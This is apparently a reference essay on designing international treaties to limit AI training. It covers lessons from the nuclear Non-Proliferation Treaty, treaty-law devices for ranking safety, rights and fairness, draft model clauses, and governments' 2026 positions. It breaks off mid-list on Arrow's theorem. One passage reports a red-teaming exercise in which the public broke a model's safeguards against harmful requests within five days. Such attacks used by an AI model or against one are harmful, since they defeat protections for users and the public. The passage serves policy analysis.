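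The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), offers two things to countries that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to help exchange equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament. Their commitment not to acquire weapons is precise and subject to inspection, but the promise of disarmament has no deadline or inspectors. Each nuclear-weapon state can also veto amendments to the treaty.

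The non-nuclear states have largely kept their side of the treaty. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and campaign group, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. The treaty had 191 parties in May 2026. Its main failures are India, Israel and Pakistan, which built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal. Finke notes that the UN does not accept that withdrawal as legitimate.

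The nuclear-weapon states have a worse record. They and the four other nuclear powers had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is a small fraction of the Cold War peak, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating any. He concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

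In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three deadlocks to a single regional issue rather than to the broken promise of disarmament. In 2022, for example, Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The latest dispute was over Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this year's failure to both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

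The drafts support this mixed explanation. Before the talks collapsed over Iran, negotiators had dropped the statement that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). BASIC, a British think tank, argues in its essay *A Broken Bargain?* that the treaty keeps its legal force but loses legitimacy when only one side has to show restraint.

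### What the bargain suggests for limits on AI training

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* refers to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in its title, and the comparison is natural. The training cap that Scher and colleagues propose would be fairer than that treaty in one respect, because it would also bind the two leading powers and open their data centres to inspection. Scher and colleagues even count the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

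But countries could keep the models they had already trained, which is a large advantage. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and most other countries have no comparable developer. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a "Compute North", which has priority access to advanced chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South", which has to rent them. A cap that lasted for decades would make it harder for the Compute South to catch up. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council in charge, and other powerful states would join later.

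The nuclear treaty's history suggests that promises to the countries left behind should be as specific as the limits on them. An agreement could state how much computing time, money or model access its members will receive and by when, and it could let inspectors check deliveries as well as training runs.

The length of the agreement also matters. The nuclear treaty's parties had to decide after 25 years whether to renew it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Non-nuclear states could then no longer threaten to let it lapse if disarmament stalled. Finke recommends that limits on AI run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. This would give poorer countries another chance to bargain, but he warns that developers who expected the limits to end could spend the time preparing to race. Drafters could reduce that danger by keeping the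 cap in force and penalising states that fail to keep their commitments, for instance by suspending their votes on exemptions.

AI is in one way easier to share safely than nuclear technology, because a developer can let people abroad use a model over the internet without giving them the model itself, and can cut off anyone who misuses it. But this control also leaves users dependent on the developer. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could break their promises or use access to extract concessions, so a country that had planned its hospitals around a foreign model might end up worse off than if it had never had one.

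### Where to place fairness between states

Someone might put fairness first because advanced AI draws on everybody's knowledge and endangers everybody, so nobody may impose that risk for the profit of a few. One objection is that equal access to a model that helps people build bioweapons would be fair but disastrous. Dennis and colleagues think that wider access could make misuse more likely and push competing developers to skip safety tests, and that nobody can recall a model once it has spread freely.

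A defender of ranking fairness above safety can reply that fairness covers burdens too. Poor countries have the fewest resources to deal with an engineered pandemic, so spreading the danger would be unfair to them. This is a good reply, but the treaty body would have to assess the danger before it could decide what was fair, so its decisions about fairness would depend largely on safety, the supposedly lower value. A strict ranking also needs a definite requirement that states can fulfil, and there is no agreed formula for a fair share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not ask for fairness to come first, and they accept that other moral considerations could outweigh their claim.

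The opposite approach is to secure safety first and share the benefits afterwards, because governments can later correct an unfair distribution but not extinction. But this approach sets no date by which AI must be safe, and the states that would decide when it is safe gain from waiting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for negotiations to end the arms race "at an early date", and 56 years later no such negotiations are under way. Waiting also hurts the nearly 700 million people who, according to Dennis and colleagues, live in extreme poverty now.

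Much of the sharing need not wait. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that about 2.2 billion people are offline. Connecting them would hardly add to the risk of catastrophe. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and with AI applications for development goals. It makes sense to postpone only sharing that is dangerous in itself, such as handing over the most capable models or the means to train them.

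States can also make fairness a condition for taking part. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for including more countries is that rules on AI have to be global to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause, and that under a pact between the two countries without global enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. A government that gives up its own AI ambitions and gets nothing in return has little reason to report a hidden data centre. It has more reason to if it would lose access to models by rejecting the safety rules.

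One objection is that sanctions would be cheaper than sharing, and Scher and colleagues keep them in reserve. Sanctions could work against one or two holdouts, but they would be harder to use against dozens of countries whose police and customs officers the coalition needs to track chips. Another objection is that sharing could start the race it is meant to prevent. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which shared technology narrows the gap and leads a lagging state to compete that would otherwise have stayed out. This is a reason to share services and money before chips and algorithms. The World Internet Conference proposes controlled transfers of all kinds, with the technology provisions of the World Trade Organization's patent and copyright agreement as a precedent. The controls would have to be much stricter for training hardware than for finished applications.

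The promises are also hard to believe. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid. Paying in advance would help, for example into a fund that opens before the limits take effect. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit to donating part of any extraordinary profits they later earn.

Another weakness of bargaining is that it rewards countries for being able to cause trouble. A state with engineers and data centres would get a generous offer, while one with neither might get nothing, although its people have at least as strong a claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments are most useful here because they support a minimum share for every country that joins, whatever its bargaining power, with anything above that left to negotiation.

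Participation is therefore the best place for fairness between states, as long as the ceiling on catastrophic risk limits which benefits they share. In the hospital dispute, the technical body could still refuse the training run if it was too dangerous. But the countries that keep their own advanced models would then have to give the hospital's patients access to an approved diagnostic model, so that sick people in a country without advanced models did not suffer for everyone's safety.

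## Writing an order of values into treaty text

Governments could agree on a ceiling for catastrophic risk, a list of protected rights and a minimum share of AI's benefits, and still argue years later about which was meant to take priority when they conflict. Treaty lawyers have several ways to settle this in advance. Some determine which of two treaties prevails, and others determine which of two values prevails within a single treaty.

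The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for how states make, interpret, change and leave treaties. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaching a treaty. In the hospital dispute, once the government had joined an agreement that gave inspectors access to training data, its privacy statute would no longer be a valid reason to keep them out. The agreement itself or another treaty would have to protect the patients.

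### Peremptory norms

The closest international law comes to a strict ranking is the peremptory norm, a rule that states may not depart from even if they all agree to. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. The *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, list eight examples: the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, the basic rules of humanitarian law, and the right of self-determination.

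A conflict voids the whole treaty. If one article of an AGI treaty required governments to torture suspected chip smugglers, the treaty's limits on training would be void too. The Commission is more lenient about decisions by international organisations, which lose their force only to the extent of the conflict. An unlawful order from a treaty's technical body would therefore lose its force without invalidating the treaty.

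Few of the values in AI agreements could qualify as peremptory norms. A peremptory norm has to be part of general international law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed, and a very large and representative majority of states has to accept that it allows no exceptions. Preventing AI catastrophes meets neither condition for now, because no general rule on AI safety exists. Fairness between states also fails both. Fairness between people qualifies in part, because the ban on racial discrimination is on the list of peremptory norms. The list does not include privacy.

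Alexander and Simon argue from the peremptory ban on genocide that states must protect people from AI as individuals, as communities and as a species. But genocide in law requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a company that risked everyone's life to develop AI first would not have that intent. The right of self-determination might be a better basis for a rule against permanent loss of human control, though no court seems to have extended it that far.

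The Commission's list is not complete, so a norm's absence from it proves little. According to the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*, a summary of the project, the drafters included only norms that the Commission had already mentioned in earlier work. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* called an earlier version of the list the "Achilles' heel" of the study, and the Netherlands saw no added value in having a list. In 2023 a United Nations draft resolution only took note of the conclusions and of governments' varied comments. If states can't readily endorse a list that includes the bans on genocide and slavery, they are unlikely to add a rule on AI soon.

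### Conflicts between treaties

Article 103 of the United Nations Charter gives members' obligations under the Charter priority over their obligations under any other international agreement. The Charter also requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council ordered every country to stop a certain kind of training run, that order would override trade agreements and an AGI treaty.

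Drafters cannot give their own treaty this rank, and the Council can act only if none of its five permanent members uses its veto. The United States and China are both permanent members, so such an order would probably not be aimed at either of them. The scope of Article 103 is also uncertain. *The Scope of the Supremacy Clause of the United Nations Charter* (2008) calls the provision's precise meaning "something of a mystery". *Does Article 103 of the Charter of the United Nations Apply only to Decisions or also to Authorizations by the Security Council?* (Kolb, 2004) examines one of the doubts, which would matter if the Council allowed governments to seize smuggled chips without requiring them to.

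Article 30 of the Vienna Convention sets the default rule for conflicts with other treaties. If two treaties deal with the same subject and have the same parties, the later one prevails wherever they are incompatible. A treaty that doesn't address conflicts can therefore create an order of values that nobody discussed. Drafters can avoid this with a conflict clause, which specifies whether their treaty gives way to others. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, does not affect states' rights and duties under existing agreements unless exercising them would seriously damage or threaten biodiversity. An AGI treaty could use a similar clause, with human survival in place of biodiversity.

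A conflict clause binds only the states that have accepted it. Suppose a country has promised a neighbour free trade in computer chips and then joins an AGI treaty that restricts chip exports and includes a clause giving it priority over all other agreements. If the neighbour stays out of the AGI treaty, it can still hold the country to the trade agreement, because a treaty creates no obligations for outsiders without their consent. The country will then have to break one of the two agreements. It is also debatable whether a treaty on AI safety and a treaty on human rights deal with "the same subject-matter", so drafters who care about the answer should state it in the treaty.

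### Purpose and primacy clauses

The opening articles of a treaty often state its object and purpose, which is roughly what the parties made it for. Under the Vienna Convention, judges must read every article in light of that purpose, and states may not exempt themselves from the treaty in ways that are incompatible with it. If one party violates a provision essential to the purpose, the others may also be entitled to suspend the treaty. An agreement whose only stated purpose was to prevent an AI catastrophe would therefore favour safety throughout, even if it never explicitly ranked values.

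This advantage disappears when a treaty has several purposes. The Framework Convention lists human rights, democracy and the rule of law together, and an AGI treaty might well include "safe, rights-respecting and equitable AI" as its aim. Each side in the hospital dispute could then cite the purpose that supported its position.

A primacy clause is more direct. Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, puts each person's welfare and interests above "the sole interest of society or science". The word "sole" weakens this ranking, because an inspector who wanted the patient files could argue that a catastrophe would kill the patients too, so the interest at stake is not society's alone.

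The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) confirms that the individual takes precedence only "in principle". The general interest comes first in the situations covered by Article 26, which permits restrictions to protect public safety, public health or the rights of others, or to prevent crime. A government might isolate a patient with a dangerous infection, for example. The drafters deliberately left out national security and the country's economic well-being, although both are grounds for limiting privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. They also exempted some provisions, such as the ban on discrimination, from any restriction under Article 26. The order of values in the Oviedo Convention therefore depends at least as much on the exceptions in Article 26 as on the general statement in Article 2.

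### Rights that an emergency cannot suspend

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some of its obligations in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", as far as the situation strictly requires. Lawyers call this derogation. Some rights are non-derogable, so no emergency can justify suspending them. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) goes through the list:

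- the right to life
- freedom from torture, cruel treatment and medical experiments without consent
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract
- no punishment under retroactive criminal laws
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

Privacy is missing, so a government could in principle suspend the hospital patients' privacy in a grave enough emergency.

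The Committee explains that some rights are on the list only because no emergency could ever make it necessary to suspend them. Jailing debtors, for example, would not help in a war. The list is therefore not a ranking of the most important rights. A non-derogable right is also not necessarily absolute, since governments may still restrict public worship under the ordinary rules, perhaps to stop an epidemic. Some rules outside the list hold in every emergency, including the bans on taking hostages and on unacknowledged detention. An AGI treaty that copied only the list would omit the ban on secret detention, even though it would protect debtors from prison.

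Emergency powers also fit AI risk badly. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), non-binding guidelines on the Covenant, let a government suspend rights only in response to an actual or imminent danger, not "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". This is a sensible defence against rulers who invent threats. But supporters of limits on AI training want governments to act years before a catastrophe, because governments may be unable to stop one that is already imminent. These supporters will mostly have to justify the limits under the rules that apply outside emergencies.

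Governments don't reliably follow the emergency procedure. They are supposed to notify each other at once when they suspend a right, but the Committee found that some had not. It sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while reading a state's regular report.

### Limitation clauses and exceptions

In normal times, a government may restrict a right on the grounds listed in a limitation clause, such as Article 26 of the Oviedo Convention. Under the Siracusa Principles, the restriction must be proportionate, and any doubt about the clause's meaning counts in favour of the right. The principles allow "national security" as a ground only against force or the threat of force, which might not cover an AI accident. "Public safety" is a better basis for AI rules because it covers danger to people's lives, physical integrity or property. An AGI treaty could remove the doubt by naming the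 prevention of AI catastrophes as a separate ground.

Trade law uses a similar device in reverse, with free trade as the rule and other values as exceptions. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) permits measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and, under a looser test, those "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. The article's opening paragraph bars governments from using any of these exceptions for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

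That paragraph was decisive in a 1998 case. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that the ban related to conservation, but ruled against the way the United States had applied it, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some of the affected countries but not others. A similar condition in an AGI treaty would help expose governments that restrict exports of AI models for commercial reasons while claiming to do so for safety.

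An exception allows a government to protect a value but doesn't oblige it to. If an AGI treaty guaranteed access to AI and made preventing catastrophe an exception, a careless government could share a dangerous model without breaking any rule. Drafters who want safety to prevail also need to include a duty to protect it.

### Reservations and numerical ceilings

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change a provision for itself. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Other states usually count as having accepted a reservation if they don't object within twelve months. If an AGI treaty put human rights first but didn't ban reservations, a government could sign it and opt out of the article that set that priority.

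The Chemical Weapons Convention bans reservations to its articles. The United States accepted that condition, but in 1998 Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a law would not justify a breach, but other governments might struggle to respond to one. A ban on reservations can also keep countries from joining, or lead negotiators to weaken the text until no country needs a reservation.

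Numerical limits are harder to evade through interpretation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and the calibre of their guns, and Finke considers it relevant to AI because it restricted technology that did not yet exist. But a numerical limit applies only to the quantity being measured, so a cap on computing power does not cover gains from better data and algorithms.

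Drafters therefore often put numbers in an annex, or give the parties a quick way to change them. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, two-thirds of the parties voting can adjust the cuts in chemicals already covered, provided they include most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries voting. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it. An AGI treaty could use this procedure to tighten a training limit and require a larger majority to relax one, which would favour safety when the parties were divided.

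### Who applies the order

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, tested one of the clearest rankings in international law. In 2001 a UN committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and the European Community froze his funds because the Security Council required it. Kadi complained that nobody had shown him the evidence. A lower European court dismissed his case, ruling that UN obligations prevailed over European law and that it could therefore check only for violations of peremptory norms.

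In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008), the Court of Justice of the European Communities overruled the lower court, although both had the same Article 103 to consider. It annulled the freeze for violating Kadi's rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property, but left the measure in force for up to three months so that the authorities could correct it. The judges insisted that they were not challenging the Security Council's primacy in international law, because they were reviewing a European regulation, and European law put fundamental rights first.

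The same could happen to an AGI treaty. If its technical body closed a data centre on secret evidence, a national court might block the order even if the treaty firmly put safety first. Drafters could reduce that risk by having the treaty provide a hearing and an independent review for the people affected.

The choice of body also affects what the words mean. Suppose inspectors may read patient files when "necessary". A technical body might ask whether the complete files would reveal more than a sample with the names removed, and the answer is nearly always yes. A court would be more likely to ask whether the sample was good enough. A conference of the parties, made up of governments, might be influenced by which country the hospital was in. Under the Vienna Convention, judges must also consider how the parties have applied a treaty, if that practice shows they agree on its meaning. If every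 government accepted for ten years that inspectors could read complete files, that could become the correct interpretation.

No single body is good at all of this. Engineers are best placed to judge how dangerous a model is, but they have no special authority on how much privacy people should lose. Judges are independent and publish their reasons, but they are slow. Governments can legitimately set a limit on risk, but they are poor judges of their own compliance. So it makes sense to split the work, provided the treaty specifies who has the last word. Otherwise, the parties may have nobody to settle their disputes. The Vienna Convention lets a state take a dispute about peremptory norms to the International Court of Justice, but most other disputes about ending or leaving a treaty go only to non-binding conciliation.

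### Review, amendment and withdrawal

An order of values lasts only as long as the states that accepted it stay in the treaty. Finke surveyed the exit terms of agreements on weapons and the environment. These terms mainly specify how a dissatisfied state can leave, and none sets conditions under which the treaty would end because it had succeeded.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice required to leave | Who has left |
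|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so | Two years, no reason needed | Japan, which ended the treaty |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, citing extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
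| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months, and not during an armed conflict | Nobody |

The missile treaty let a party withdraw if extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. Each country judges its own supreme interests, so a clause like this ranks national security above everything else in the treaty. Even without an exit clause, a state may leave a treaty on twelve months' notice if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

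A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks the most likely example would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and this one has been discussed so much that they could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

Finke recommends a fixed term of five years for a training cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which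 took about four months. Members who saw an outsider start building one would therefore still have time to stay ahead.

These terms imply an order of values. If the parties are deadlocked after five years, the cap lapses, so the default favors freedom to develop AI. The short notice period gives staying ahead of outsiders priority over keeping the cap. Finke's reason for both is that governments may refuse to join, or may cheat, if they feel trapped. But drafters who believe safety should come first ought to reverse the default, so that the cap continues until the parties agree on how to relax it. Finke himself would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build advanced AI.

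The conditions for relaxing a cap are hard to write. One possible condition is that a model's safeguards withstand attack. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model answer ten harmful requests, and none got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Another possible condition is a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. A few years without incidents under the cap would also be weak evidence of what might happen without it.

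Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. If half the members of an AGI treaty agreed to put human rights above safety and the rest refused, the original order would still govern relations between the two groups. An inspector might then have to apply different rules in different countries. Drafters can avoid this by requiring unanimity, but that makes a bad ranking almost impossible to correct. They can instead let a large majority bind everyone, which some governments would never accept for the ranking itself but may be more willing to accept for the numbers in an annex.

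### Three model clauses

The clauses below are models written for this reference, and no government has proposed them. Each assumes a treaty with a technical body of experts and a review court. The first puts catastrophic safety first:

> 1. A measure that substantially reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe prevails over any conflicting obligation in this Agreement, to the extent of the conflict.
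> 2. An AI catastrophe is the death of one million people or more, or the permanent loss of people's ability to govern themselves, as a result of the actions or use of AI systems.
> 3. The Technical Body decides whether a measure meets paragraph 1. Its decision takes effect at once.

"Substantially" is the most important word, because without it a tiny reduction in risk would justify any sacrifice. The clause omits "necessary", so the technical body need not look for a milder measure. "In this Agreement" limits the clause's reach, so governments would still have to obey their human rights treaties. Peremptory norms would apply regardless of the clause. Deleting "in this Agreement" would create conflicts with other treaties that the clause could not resolve.

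The second puts human rights first:

> 1. No measure under this Agreement may limit a human right further than the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows, whether or not the party concerned has ratified the Covenant.
> 2. Preventing an AI catastrophe is a legitimate aim for limiting a right, even if the danger is not imminent. Whoever proposes the measure must show that it is necessary and proportionate.
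> 3. Anyone whose rights a measure limits may challenge it before the Review Court, which may suspend it.

The word "allows" brings in the whole Covenant, including its absolute ban on torture, its more flexible protection of privacy and its emergency rules. The phrase about ratification is there mainly because of China, and would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. The phrase "even if the danger is not imminent" lets governments act before it is too late. That concession to safety applies only to ordinary limits on rights and does not make it easier to declare an emergency.

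The third sets a floor for each value and leaves other conflicts to a proportionality test:

> 1. No party may permit the training or use of an AI system that exceeds a limit in Annex I.
> 2. No measure under this Agreement may violate a right in Annex II, whatever the danger.
> 3. Within those bounds, a measure that sets back safety, human rights, or fairness between people or between states must serve another of these values and be suitable, necessary and proportionate.
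> 4. The Technical Body advises on the limits in Annex I, and the Conference of the Parties sets them. The Review Court decides disputes under paragraphs 2 and 3.

"Permit" makes governments responsible for private companies, and "training or use" covers models that a company never releases. "Whatever the danger" means that the rights in Annex II hold even if a government sees no other way to stay within Annex I, so Annex II has to be short. It could contain the bans on torture, slavery, arbitrary killing and secret detention, while privacy would fall under paragraph 3. Annex I should contain things that inspectors can check, such as computing power or the results of specified tests, because nobody can yet measure the probability of catastrophe well enough to enforce a limit on it.

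## Getting states with different priorities to agree

States have to consent to whichever model clause the drafters choose, and their priorities differ. Some governments mainly want protection from other countries' AI, some want access to it, and some want to keep their lead in AI. An order of values that attracts one group may deter another from joining.

### What governments put first on paper

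In December 2023 the OECD's staff asked governments that had endorsed its AI principles to choose the top five opportunities and the top five risks of generative AI from prepared lists. Among the seventeen that answered on opportunities, productivity came first, closely followed by healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. Seven answered on risks. The OECD reports that most of them saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, and that most also considered bias and risks to safety serious. Three governments added other risks, including threats to human rights and democratic processes, so the prepared list probably didn't include them.

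A government with five choices could pick both bias and safety without deciding which mattered more. When the staff asked about policy priorities, the most common answer was "governance", which every government can support because it doesn't specify a goal.

Legislation is better evidence than a completed form because it takes more effort to produce. In *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, Fritz and Giardini (2024) went through 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions paragraph by paragraph and assigned each requirement to one of the five OECD principles. Over 40 percent of the requirements in the EU's AI Act concerned accountability, as did over 30 percent of those in the United States. China devoted over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness, the largest share of any jurisdiction. Safety made up about 20 percent everywhere. Transparency was most prominent outside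 these three powers, at over 25 percent. Inclusive growth was the least common principle, and its largest share was slightly over 10 percent, in the United States.

These counts show where legislators went into detail, but not what they valued most. A ban on a whole class of AI systems may need only one provision, while a duty to keep records may need ten. The "fairness" category follows the OECD's second principle, which also covers human rights, so China's figure cannot show how it would rank the two. Governments with similar shares for safety may still disagree about it. Fritz and Giardini warn that governments pursue the same principle by different means. For transparency, some give people a right to information, some demand public disclosure and some require watermarks on AI-generated content. Above all, a count cannot show which requirement takes priority when two conflict.

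### What the public and practitioners rank first

Researchers can ask people to compare values directly. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 743 Americans, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners considered the values less important than the public did, and emphasised different ones. Liberal respondents were more likely than others to prioritise fairness, but people who reported experiencing discrimination were not.

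In *Artificial intelligence ethics by design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2022) asked 1,099 Germans about a system for detecting tax fraud. Overall, the respondents gave largely equal weight to seven principles, including fairness, security, accountability and privacy. But when the researchers grouped people by their answers, the groups had quite different priorities. A population can therefore seem indifferent between values on average even when its members disagree.

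Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and each covers everyday AI in one rich democracy. The Millennium Project's later panel was more international and did consider AGI, but its ratings do not rank the values either. A negotiator would have little evidence for claiming that the world's public wants safety, or rights, to come first.

### From safety to impact

The British government called the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, an "AI Safety Summit". The next one, in Seoul in 2024, was simply an AI summit. The theme was "action" in Paris in 2025 and "impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, the organisers have dropped the word "safety", and the declaration adopted in New Delhi is empty language that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything.

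The summit titles alone are weak evidence, because each host picks its own. Leading developers made safety commitments in Seoul even though "safety" was no longer in the title. "Impact" also suits countries whose main worry is missing out on AI. But broader themes have not produced firmer agreements. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement in Paris, and India obtained only voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to study the effects of AI.

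### Where governments stood in 2026

President Trump puts growth and the American lead first. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), though he promised the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Bloomberg's version has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters to a negotiator because someone who opposes only globalist regulation could still accept a deal with one rival, or strict rules at home.

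Chinese officials emphasise development. Vice President Han Zheng asked the same General Assembly to keep development at the centre of the international agenda and to narrow the digital divide, according to Xinhua's *China to work with all countries to build a community* (2026). He also wanted countries to respect each other's social systems, which would make it hard for a treaty court to apply one standard of human rights. In May, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, said that AI must stay under human control and must not become "a game only for the rich countries", according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater good* (2026).

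The European Union is the main advocate of binding rules and has accepted them for its own companies. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the Commission, include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. They want mandatory testing before companies release their most advanced models, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution to set standards and verify compliance. They also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

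The call puts safety and fairness between states side by side but does not mention human rights by name, saying only that AI must comply with international law. This omission may have made it easier for the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates to sign the same text as the prime minister of Denmark. The statement is not binding and does not define the capability thresholds at which the institution would convene governments, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, although President Macron called for stronger controls the same week, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

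Developing countries would gain the most from a fair share of AI but have the least say in how it develops. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that more than 150 countries have no major computing hub for AI and that 118 belong to none of the existing international AI governance initiatives. But developing countries do not form one bloc. Brazil's President Lula used his September speech to demand regulation of large technology companies, Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and India has joined an American-led group on secure supply chains.

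The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is meant to include all states. It is a forum for exchanging evidence and experience, with no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even so, CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the United States among the countries that do not support it. At the AI summit held alongside the Dialogue, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker reports that an official of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable for now.

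Some of the people in Geneva saw technical standards as a way round this. The ITU has adopted a standard for benchmarking AI models, and a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. Standards can spread without a treaty because companies that meet them find it easier to sell their products. But whoever writes a test for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI also decides what those words mean, so a committee of engineers could set an order of values that no government has voted for.

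### Why a vote may produce no order

States could try to settle the order by voting. Suppose three hypothetical blocs of equal size rank safety, human rights and fairness between states as follows.

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Rights | Fairness |
| 2 | Rights | Fairness | Safety |
| 3 | Fairness | Safety | Rights |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer safety to rights, and blocs 1 and 2 prefer rights to fairness. If majority preferences were consistent, a majority would also prefer safety to fairness, but blocs 2 and 3 prefer fairness to safety. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each bloc's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

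The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is between safety and rights, safety wins and then loses to fairness. If it is between rights and fairness, rights wins and then loses to safety. The value left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the winner. Requiring a two-thirds majority, the Vienna Convention's default for adopting a treaty text at a conference, would not help, because every majority in the example is exactly two-thirds. A higher threshold would stop the cycle, but only because no value could then beat any other.

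In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered every rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

1. The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's order of two options depends only on how its members order those two.
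4. No member's ranking always decides the result.

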